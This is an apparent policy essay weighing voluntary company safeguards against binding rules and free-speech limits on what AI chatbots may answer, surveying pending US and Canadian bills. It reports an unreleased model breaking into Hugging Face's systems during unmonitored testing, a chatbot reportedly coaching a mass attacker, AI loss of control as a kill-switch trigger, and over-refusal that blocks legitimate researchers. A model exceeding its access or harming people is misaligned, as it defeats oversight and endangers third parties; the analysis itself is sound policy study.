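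Companies can also respond quickly. Anthropic's plan from October 2024, reproduced on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describes classifiers that read questions and answers as they appear, slower programs that examine suspicious exchanges afterwards, and a procedure for when someone finds a way past both. Staff would retrain the classifiers on the new trick and test them. If they couldn't fix the problem immediately, they would change the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which a company could plausibly do within hours. Redrawing the line between permitted and forbidden biology takes longer, but Anthropic did it for Fable 5 far faster than a legislature amends a statute.

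Critics can reply that a law doesn't have to specify a classifier. California requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves them free to retrain their systems at any time. So the speed at which companies can change their safeguards is a strong argument against a statutory list of forbidden answers, but a weak one against requiring companies to have safeguards and test them. Companies can also use that speed to loosen their restrictions.

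Companies' expertise has limits too. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A government agency with less access would probably have underestimated the model as well, but a simple rule that companies must monitor every powerful model during testing wouldn't have required anyone to predict its abilities.

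OpenAI's next steps are better evidence for the voluntary approach. It made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training. No statute specifically required either step. Both followed an embarrassing failure, though, so they are stronger evidence that a company will correct itself after an incident than that it will prevent one.

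### Laws that go out of date

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that technology outruns legislation and that flexible standards adapt better. The companies' own safety frameworks have dated quickly, which supports his argument. In August 2026 OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons only three months after rewriting its whole policy. If the experts who write these documents can't make them last three years, a statute with the same content would probably have aged just as badly and been harder to replace.

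Governor Newsom of California used a similar argument in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on frontier models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 lets each company write its own safeguards, and he evidently objected less to that kind of law.

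The administration prefers rules for particular industries to a general AI law. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued for that approach at an international summit in New Delhi, where the closing declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reported. For dangerous knowledge, the agencies already responsible for chemicals, pathogens or explosives would deal with AI where it affects their work. These agencies have scientific knowledge that a new AI regulator would lack. But a general chatbot answers questions in all these fields at once, and the agency that licenses explosives has no obvious power over a company that sells only text.

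### Complying with the minimum

Defenders also worry that a company with a legal standard to meet will do only what the standard requires. For example, a model can pass China's refusal test without being asked anything about making a weapon. An engineer whose bonus depends on the test would naturally work on the questions in it.

OpenAI's experience is more mixed. The company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new document uses California's threshold for catastrophe, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. But its description of a model that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons is almost word for word the one OpenAI wrote voluntarily a year earlier.

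Both sides can cite this comparison. OpenAI did not retreat to the legal minimum, so a binding rule need not weaken voluntary efforts. But on biology, the law seems to have led OpenAI to write a new document without changing its threshold, which is roughly what the law's opponents expected. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI would have kept that threshold for long if no law had required it to publish one.

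### The cost to smaller companies

Fixed compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms. A board committee, a legal team and an outside audit cost a startup nearly as much as they cost Google, but Google can spread the expense over far more customers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, has campaigned on this point on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 partly because of the burden on developers.

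Some safeguards, however, are about as expensive for a large company as for a small one in proportion to its size, such as monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as California did from most of SB 53. Anthropic, which would benefit if rules kept out competitors, recommends sparing smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden". Exemptions carry a risk, though, because a small company's model could still give a dangerous answer.

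The voluntary approach can favour large companies too. When the White House discussed its framework for reviewing new models in August 2026, it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from companies that didn't know what the unpublished rules required. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. A small firm can hire a lawyer to interpret a statute, but it can't prepare for expectations that its largest competitors discussed with officials in private.

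### Customers and insurers

Defenders expect market pressure to achieve much of what a regulator would. A business that builds a product on an AI model doesn't want the product to embarrass customers or help someone attack the business's own network. Insurers can charge careless developers more. Buyers can consult assessments such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent reviewers grade the leading companies on safety.

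Safeguards can even create a market. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI gave a few customers it had checked access to GPT-6 Cyber, which looks for security flaws and develops ways to exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. OpenAI could hardly have sold such a tool to everyone. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes similar access for trusted institutions that work on defences against biological threats. In both cases the company has a commercial reason to check who its customers are.

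But buyers mostly reward safety that protects them. If a chatbot helps a stranger release a pathogen, the victims are unlikely to be the customers who chose it for its price and convenience. Some customers, including honest biologists tired of refusals, would prefer fewer safeguards. The US government is a very large customer and could demand more safeguards. Its 2025 AI Action Plan instead requires companies selling language models to federal agencies to make them "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*.

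An insurer has reason to care about a dangerous answer only if the company whose model gave it might have to pay for the consequences. Anyone who relies on insurers to discipline AI companies therefore also relies on courts, and can't consistently support shielding the companies from lawsuits.

OpenAI has described safety as a competitive disadvantage. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, and later acknowledged that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for common standards so that careful developers don't lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Careful developers would not need such standards to protect them if customers fully rewarded caution.

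### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the leading companies now want binding rules, which complicates the argument that they manage well without them. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes tests for severe risks, comparable public reports, outside audits and a safety condition for government purchases. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that third parties should probably decide which frontier developers must justify the safety of their systems, and whether the justifications are good enough.

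Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would lose business and influence, and the public would be no safer. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The same pressure led OpenAI to reserve the right to lower its safeguards after a rival's release.

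The companies are asking for tests, reports and audits, which regulate how a company manages risk. In the blueprint described above, OpenAI doesn't ask Congress to decide which questions about toxins a model may answer, so a person could accept the whole blueprint and still want companies to write the restrictions. A defender can also say that established companies have often welcomed regulation they can afford and their challengers can't. That suspicion is fair but less persuasive, and it fits Anthropic's proposal poorly because Anthropic wants to spare small developers.

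Defenders can also argue that the government isn't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, criticises it for listing obligations, such as tests, audits and comparable reports, without stating what has to exist before anyone can meet them. On this view, a law passed now would oblige companies to buy audits before anyone had agreed on what a good audit examines, and the Accord allows time to work that out. This is a good reason to delay detailed requirements, but a weaker reason to delay a penalty for breaking promises that companies have already published.

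Defenders also cite the Accord in answer to Anthropic's worry about competitors, since six companies that raise their standards together don't have to fear one another. But Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed, and any signatory can leave. Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. Competitors who agree to withhold the same answers might face a similar claim, so even a voluntary system may need a law permitting the companies to cooperate.

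## The case for binding rules, and the forms they could take

Supporters of binding rules argue that even a conscientious AI company has too little reason to protect people who aren't its customers, and that it loses money if it is much more careful than its rivals. OpenAI has moved some way toward this view. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory national ones. But most of the bills that would create such rules regulate models and company procedures, and hardly any would specify what a model may not answer.

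### People outside the bargain

A company and its customer agree on the terms of a chatbot subscription. If the customer then uses the chatbot to help poison a stranger, the stranger bears the harm without having agreed to anything. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction, and it leads companies to spend too little on safety. Suppose a stricter classifier would cost a company $50 million a year in computing and lost customers, and would prevent $200 million of harm to strangers. Society would be better off with it. But if the company expects that harm to cost it only $20 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, it would lose money by adding the classifier, so it leaves the classifier out.

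The argument fits weapons better than self-harm, because the person at risk of self-harm is usually the customer. But a child or someone in crisis can hardly bargain. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, compares chatbots with toys and cars, for which Congress set safety duties in advance because courts mostly act after an injury.

Refusals can harm outsiders too. If a classifier keeps blocking a biologist who might have developed a drug, the patients who go without it are also third parties. So the externality argument supports a legal minimum only if AI answers endanger outsiders more than refusals do, which depends partly on uplift.

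### Two companies and a penalty

An example with two companies and invented numbers illustrates the competition argument. The companies sell similar chatbots, and each chooses strict or lax safeguards. The table shows one company's yearly earnings in hundreds of millions of dollars.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Company is strict | 10 | 7 |
| Company is lax | 12 | 8 |

If both companies are strict, each earns 10. A lax company facing a strict one wins customers who are tired of refusals and saves on monitoring, so it earns 12 and its rival earns 7. If both are lax, neither has that advantage, and each earns 8. A company therefore earns more by being lax whether its rival is strict (12 instead of 10) or lax (8 instead of 7), so both end up lax and earn 8 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how a company could sincerely ask for a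 law that binds it, since each company would earn 2 more if a law kept both strict.

A penalty for laxity can change a company's choice. The company will consider the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that exceeds 2, a lax company facing a strict one keeps less than 10, and strictness is more profitable whatever the rival does. If it is between 1 and 2, laxity is still more profitable against a strict rival but not against a lax one. The likely result is that one company is strict and the other lax, so a poisoner could still get help from the lax company.

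In this example the expected penalty has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small unless a court counted more than 200 violations. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, which would be enough if the company had more than about a 13% chance of paying it.

Customers could make the law unnecessary. Suppose buyers who care about safety leave a lax company for a strict one, shifting earnings of 3 between them. A lax company facing a strict one then earns 9, less than the 10 it would get by being strict. A strict company facing a lax one earns 10, more than the 8 it would get by becoming lax too. With any shift above 2, each company earns more by being strict, whatever its rival does. Nonnecke cites US car safety ratings, which led manufacturers to compete on safety because buyers looked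 for it. But a government agency ran the crash tests and published the ratings, and the buyers were protecting themselves.

Companies might also hold each other to a promise such as the White House Accord. If each threatens to turn lax for good once the other does, a company that cheats earns 12 for one year and 8 in every later year, while one that keeps the promise earns 10 every year. A company that values next year's earnings at more than half of this year's would therefore keep its promise. Most companies probably meet that condition, but the threat works only if a rival notices the cheating, and an unannounced loosening of a classifier is hard to detect from outside. The threat also fails if a company believes that a lead this year could win it the market permanently.

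Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development in September 2026. Anthropic could act alone in giving outside evaluators access to its offices, but the rest of his plan needed coordination among companies and governments, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Nobody has measured what companies actually earn by being strict or lax. If a lax company earned only 9 against a strict rival, two strict companies would have no reason to change. The table also leaves out the harm to strangers. If two lax companies earned 11 each, neither would ask Congress for a law, and the case for one would rest entirely on that externality.

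### The least careful company

If four companies block a question about producing a toxin and a fifth answers it, an attacker will use the fifth, and the other four will have done little more than delay the attacker. Public safety therefore depends more on the weakest safeguards than on the average. Voluntary safeguards can raise the average, but only a law can force an unwilling company to strengthen the weakest ones.

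This argument is hard to reconcile with the exemptions that nearly everyone wants for small developers. Lehane asks for rules that apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", but he also predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. If he is right, a law limited to those laboratories will eventually fail to cover the models with the weakest safeguards.

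### Rules without appeal

Private rules also lack public accountability. An AI company's staff decide what its model may tell a toxicologist and which threats to report to the police, and the public cannot vote them out. A biologist whom OpenAI drops from its trusted access programme can ask OpenAI to reconsider, but OpenAI has kept that decision for itself. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) argues that the public cannot tell whether a company's safety system works when the company keeps its threshold for action private.

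A regulator usually has to publish its rules, and a court can overturn its decisions. But government control doesn't guarantee openness. The White House, for example, has not published its review framework. The accountability argument therefore supports legislation that allows court challenges much more than it supports informal government pressure.

### Banned answers

The GUARD Act comes closest of the pending American bills to banning particular answers. It would criminalise offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it might draw minors into sexually explicit conduct, with fines of up to $100,000 per offence. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that the bill would also penalise companies whose chatbots encourage self-harm. The bill would ban users under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate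 friendship or therapy, and would prohibit any chatbot from presenting itself as a doctor or lawyer.

Federal prosecutors would enforce the criminal provisions. To protect minors, companies would have to verify every user's age with an identity document or a similarly reliable method. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the requirement could even cover search engines that use AI.

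The bill doesn't ban answers about weapons, poisons or hacking. Such a ban would need exemptions for legitimate uses, and in toxicology those would cover most of the field. Legislators can ban chatbots from having sexual conversations with children without such exemptions because none of those conversations are legitimate.

Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would ban software designed to circumvent a model's safety controls. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) presented it as a measure against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. The bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead testing of AI models. If the ban applied to chatbots generally, it would support their refusals without defining what they must refuse. But it wouldn't stop a user who gets past a refusal with a clever question, and a broadly worded ban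 might hinder researchers who use the same software to find weaknesses.

### A duty of care

In September 2026, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a federal duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the duty would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The secretary wouldn't have to wait for an injury, as a court hearing a claim for damages would. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, so the duty might not extend to ordinary explosives or self-harm.

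Canada's Bill C-34 is more specific about what chatbots tell people. The government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* lists seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence, promotes terrorism or induces a child to self-harm. A chatbot service would have to lower the risk that its chatbot communicates any of this content or encourages suicide or violence. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a support service with a human available.

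A new Digital Safety Commission could fine a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. Criminal fines for the worst offences could reach 5%, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Companies could defend themselves by showing due diligence.

None of the seven categories covers dangerous knowledge as such. The bill would clearly apply to a chatbot that urged an angry user to attack someone, but it might not apply to a neutral, accurate explanation of how to make a toxin, because such an explanation doesn't incite anyone.

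The main weakness of a duty of care is vagueness. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed points out that the bill requires "adequate" measures from chatbot services but, unlike for social media, gives no criteria for adequacy. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. One member of parliament had replied that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill.

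Critics of C-34 expect its fines to make social media companies remove more speech than they need to, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Chatbot companies could over-refuse for the same reason. The bill says that safety measures must not unreasonably limit expression, but that requirement is as vague as the duty itself. But vagueness also helps small companies. Nonnecke notes that courts judge reasonableness by circumstances, so they would probably expect less of a startup than of Google.

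### Review before release

The American AI Security Act would create the pre-release review that President Trump's June order expressly did not create. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on November 10, 2026. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reported that the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

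Those recommendations could well cover what models tell users. If the NSA found a model too helpful on nerve agents, it might recommend a stricter classifier, and the developer would have to install one. Although the bill regulates models rather than their answers, it could let an intelligence agency shape what they refuse to answer, probably without the public learning the details.

If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency might let dangerous models through unexamined. The rule's effects would also depend heavily on what the Commerce Department counted as a substantial modification. If changing a classifier counted, Anthropic might have had to wait up to 60 days to reduce Fable 5's over-refusal in August.

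Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about classified weapons knowledge. But the NSA's expertise is in codes and computers, so it would presumably need help with pathogens. A review before release would also come too late for some incidents. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the company would have had to submit it for review.

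### Orders to stop a model

Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could halt one by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

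Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after the June export controls. Under the draft, a judge would have asked to see evidence first. That would help protect Anthropic and other companies from arbitrary shutdowns.

But requiring the danger to be imminent works poorly for dangerous knowledge. A model that explains pathogens too well endangers people through a future user nobody has identified. A company's lawyers could argue that the danger isn't imminent until that user starts work, by which time blocking the model would achieve little. The list of risks also omits chemical and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

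The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the Senate draft, the government would also decide first, and the company could then go to court. A company fighting an emergency order might lose weeks of business even if it eventually won, whereas Anthropic's draft would presumably keep a model online until a judge ruled.

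The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to slow down a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and come from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. In the example of the two companies, ten days of that penalty would outweigh a year's gain from laxity.

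The bill responds mainly to models that act on their own. Its triggers include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A chatbot that explains a poison to a murderer is answering a question, as it was built to do, so the bill might not apply, and if it did, the order would come after the deaths.

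### Outside audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted, would require auditors to check both whether a company follows its own rules and whether those rules are good enough. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California's SB 53 sets none.

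The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an assessment from an organisation licensed by the department. Assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both the probability and the size of a catastrophe. For example, a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model expected to bring benefits of $11 billion could pass. That may alarm supporters of strict safeguards, but the same test would let assessors consider the useful research that excessive refusals prevent.

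A licensed organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a reason to be strict with the companies that hire them. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. It lets companies pay their evaluators directly if the fee doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still be lenient.

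Audits also don't cover what the law leaves out. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion for public information as SB 53 and also covers only catastrophes, so an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot gives harmful advice to suicidal users.

OpenAI's September proposal belongs in this group because it builds on the tests, audits and reports in the company's earlier blueprint. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that well-funded laboratories already do everything on the list, so the law would cost OpenAI little and could burden smaller companies. It added that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Lehane's proposed exemption for startups addresses part of the objection. A law that only required current practice would still have some value, because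 companies could no longer abandon that practice when a competitor did.

### A duty to report dangerous users

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five secondary school students. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated detection and human review, but had not told the police. It said the information it had then did not meet its threshold for a referral. Bruno recounts that the company later told federal ministers it would refer the same account under its revised protocol. After the attack, OpenAI found a second account and passed it to the police.

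British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21. The province alleges that the company ignored its own reviewers' advice to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already apologised for not alerting the authorities. The courts have not decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible, and nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

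OpenAI now has a direct line to the RCMP's cybercrime centre and has reviewed past cases. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is examining OpenAI's practices, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for a change to the Criminal Code, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. After media reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that he might have meant the existing bill.

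Under Bill C-34, the Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, and chatbot services would have to be open about their own reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The bill would not create a duty to report, so OpenAI would still decide whom to report, but the public could judge its standard.

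There are good reasons to be cautious about reporting users to the police. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The police would receive about 100,000 false reports, more than a thousand for every real one. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist or a pathogen researcher from someone planning a crime, and that a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions.

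TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, which quotes Barez, also reports a warning from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Some professionals, such as therapists, must warn potential victims, but unlike AI companies, they are trained to assess threats and answer to a licensing body. Sharma adds that biased monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups more often. People in crisis might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them.

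These objections are strongest against a duty to report everything a detector flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, human reviewers had already examined the account. A duty that began only when trained reviewers found a credible threat would produce far fewer false reports, but a company could avoid it by employing fewer reviewers. Legislators could close that gap by requiring companies to monitor conversations, though this would reduce users' privacy further.

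### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would regulate | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and minors' access to companions | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30 |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | What chatbots communicate and how they behave, through a general duty | Committee hearings were nearly over, with amendments to follow in the new year |
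| Senate duty-of-care draft | Models and procedures | Senators were negotiating in September and had published no text |
| American AI Security Act | Whole models, with possible effects on answers | Two House committees received it after its introduction in November |
| Anthropic's draft | Models and procedures | The company was circulating it privately in Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Whole models | Lieu planned to press for it in the new Congress |
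| FRONTIER Act | Procedures, and whole models in an emergency | The Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | Model testing and circumvention software | Warner announced it in July |

Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

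Some Democrats want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Warner and two other Democratic senators have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. But President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

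Bill C-34 is more likely to pass because Canada's governing Liberals hold a majority. But DLA Piper expected that the bill's provisions might take years to come fully into force, since the government still has to write most of the detailed rules.

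## The free-speech case against government rules on AI answers

Free-speech advocates object to many of these proposals because they don't think the state should decide what an adult may learn, even if its officials would mostly decide well. They object less to restrictions that companies set themselves. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech under the US Constitution, restrains the government and leaves OpenAI and Anthropic free to refuse whatever they like.

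### What adults may learn

FIRE is a US civil liberties group that grew out of disputes over campus speech. In *The case for treating adults as adults when it comes to AI*, it argues that adults can judge ideas for themselves and that the remedy for a bad idea is more speech. It also argues that a government allowed to decide which messages are too dangerous to hear will almost certainly abuse that power. FIRE was responding to lawsuits over psychological harm and feared that companies would have to treat every adult user as if they were on suicide watch.

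This argument works better for ideas than for instructions. Readers can reject an extremist pamphlet and critics can answer it, but nobody can rebut a correct method for producing a toxin, and a poisoning victim never had a chance to judge it. Self-harm fits the argument better in one respect, because the adult who asks is also the one at risk. But a person in crisis is unlike the calm, independent reader FIRE has in mind.

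The advocates' second worry is that a government with the power to ban dangerous answers would also ban unwelcome ones. EFF (2025), the digital rights group that opposed the GUARD Act's age checks, warned that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called the resulting power over what AI may tell people "almost limitless". China is the obvious example, because its refusal test for AI models lists subversion alongside terrorism.

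*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, compares government control of a language model to Soviet censorship. In Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, books disappear from a library and histories return in new versions. A government that controlled a language model could make such changes silently and for everyone at once. They would be harder to notice than a gap on a shelf, because a user who gets a bland answer has no way of knowing that an official asked for it.

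American officials have given the advocates some evidence. In March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Department of Defense from declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Brown, 2026, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Lin found that the government seemed to want to make an example of the company for its public stance. The case concerned a contract, not what Claude tells users. Still, an administration that would use a security power against a company over its opinions might well use a power over dangerous answers the same way.

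In The Eternally Radical Idea's *Nico Perrino on the most important free speech fight*, FIRE president Greg Lukianoff adds that governments rarely give such powers back. That is often true, but it doesn't mean that every power grows. In 1999 Congress made it a crime to teach bomb-making for a violent purpose, and the law has not stopped the sale of chemistry textbooks.

The advocates also distinguish a company's refusal from a legal ban. If Claude won't answer, the user can ask another company's model, which may well have different rules, whereas a law would bind every lawful chatbot. This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because people could still use libraries and scientific journals under a law about AI answers, and if all the large companies train their models to refuse the same question, their users are hardly better off than under a ban. The more lasting difference is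 that a company can correct a foolish restriction in a few weeks, which is faster than legislators can usually change a law.

Informal pressure blurs the distinction further. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If an official threatened a company with export controls unless its model stopped giving certain lawful answers, the company could probably sue. But it might comply quietly instead, and its users would then assume the refusals were the company's own choice.

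### Whether anyone is speaking

The free-speech case matters in court only if an AI answer counts as speech or if restricting it burdens someone's speech rights. When a law restricts protected speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, and it usually loses. When a law burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

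The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in a 2023 essay, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, that the First Amendment generally protects AI answers. They concede that a program has no constitutional rights, and base their argument on the rights of AI companies and users. A company's staff decide how its model should respond to broad classes of questions, so the answers partly express the company's choices. Users have a right to receive information. They also have a right to speak, which they exercise when they draft a letter or an article with a chatbot's help. The three consider the users' rights more important than the company's.

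Barthold supports the listener's part of this argument with Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), federal law let the post office hold back a man's Chinese communist magazine unless he returned a postcard asking for it. The Court struck down the requirement because it limited the reader's own rights, even though the magazine's publisher was in China. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) in September, Barthold made the same point by saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights.

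In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the law didn't require him to know what was in the book. A bookseller liable for every page would stock only what he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. Barthold concludes that the government can't avoid the listener's rights by pressuring the AI company instead. The comparison is good because no company can read all its model's answers in advance.

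Peter Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, rejects the free-speech argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that protected speech must be a communication from someone with First Amendment rights. In his view, the model has no such rights, and its developers aren't communicating through its answers because they built a system that can say almost anything, including things they have never considered or would reject. They also don't write the model's internal rules by hand and can't reliably predict its answers. Salib compares them to parents, who don't speak through their children.

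The user isn't the speaker either, because people ask a chatbot questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The company can't claim the answers as its speech, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it, and Salib has already argued that none of them is speaking.

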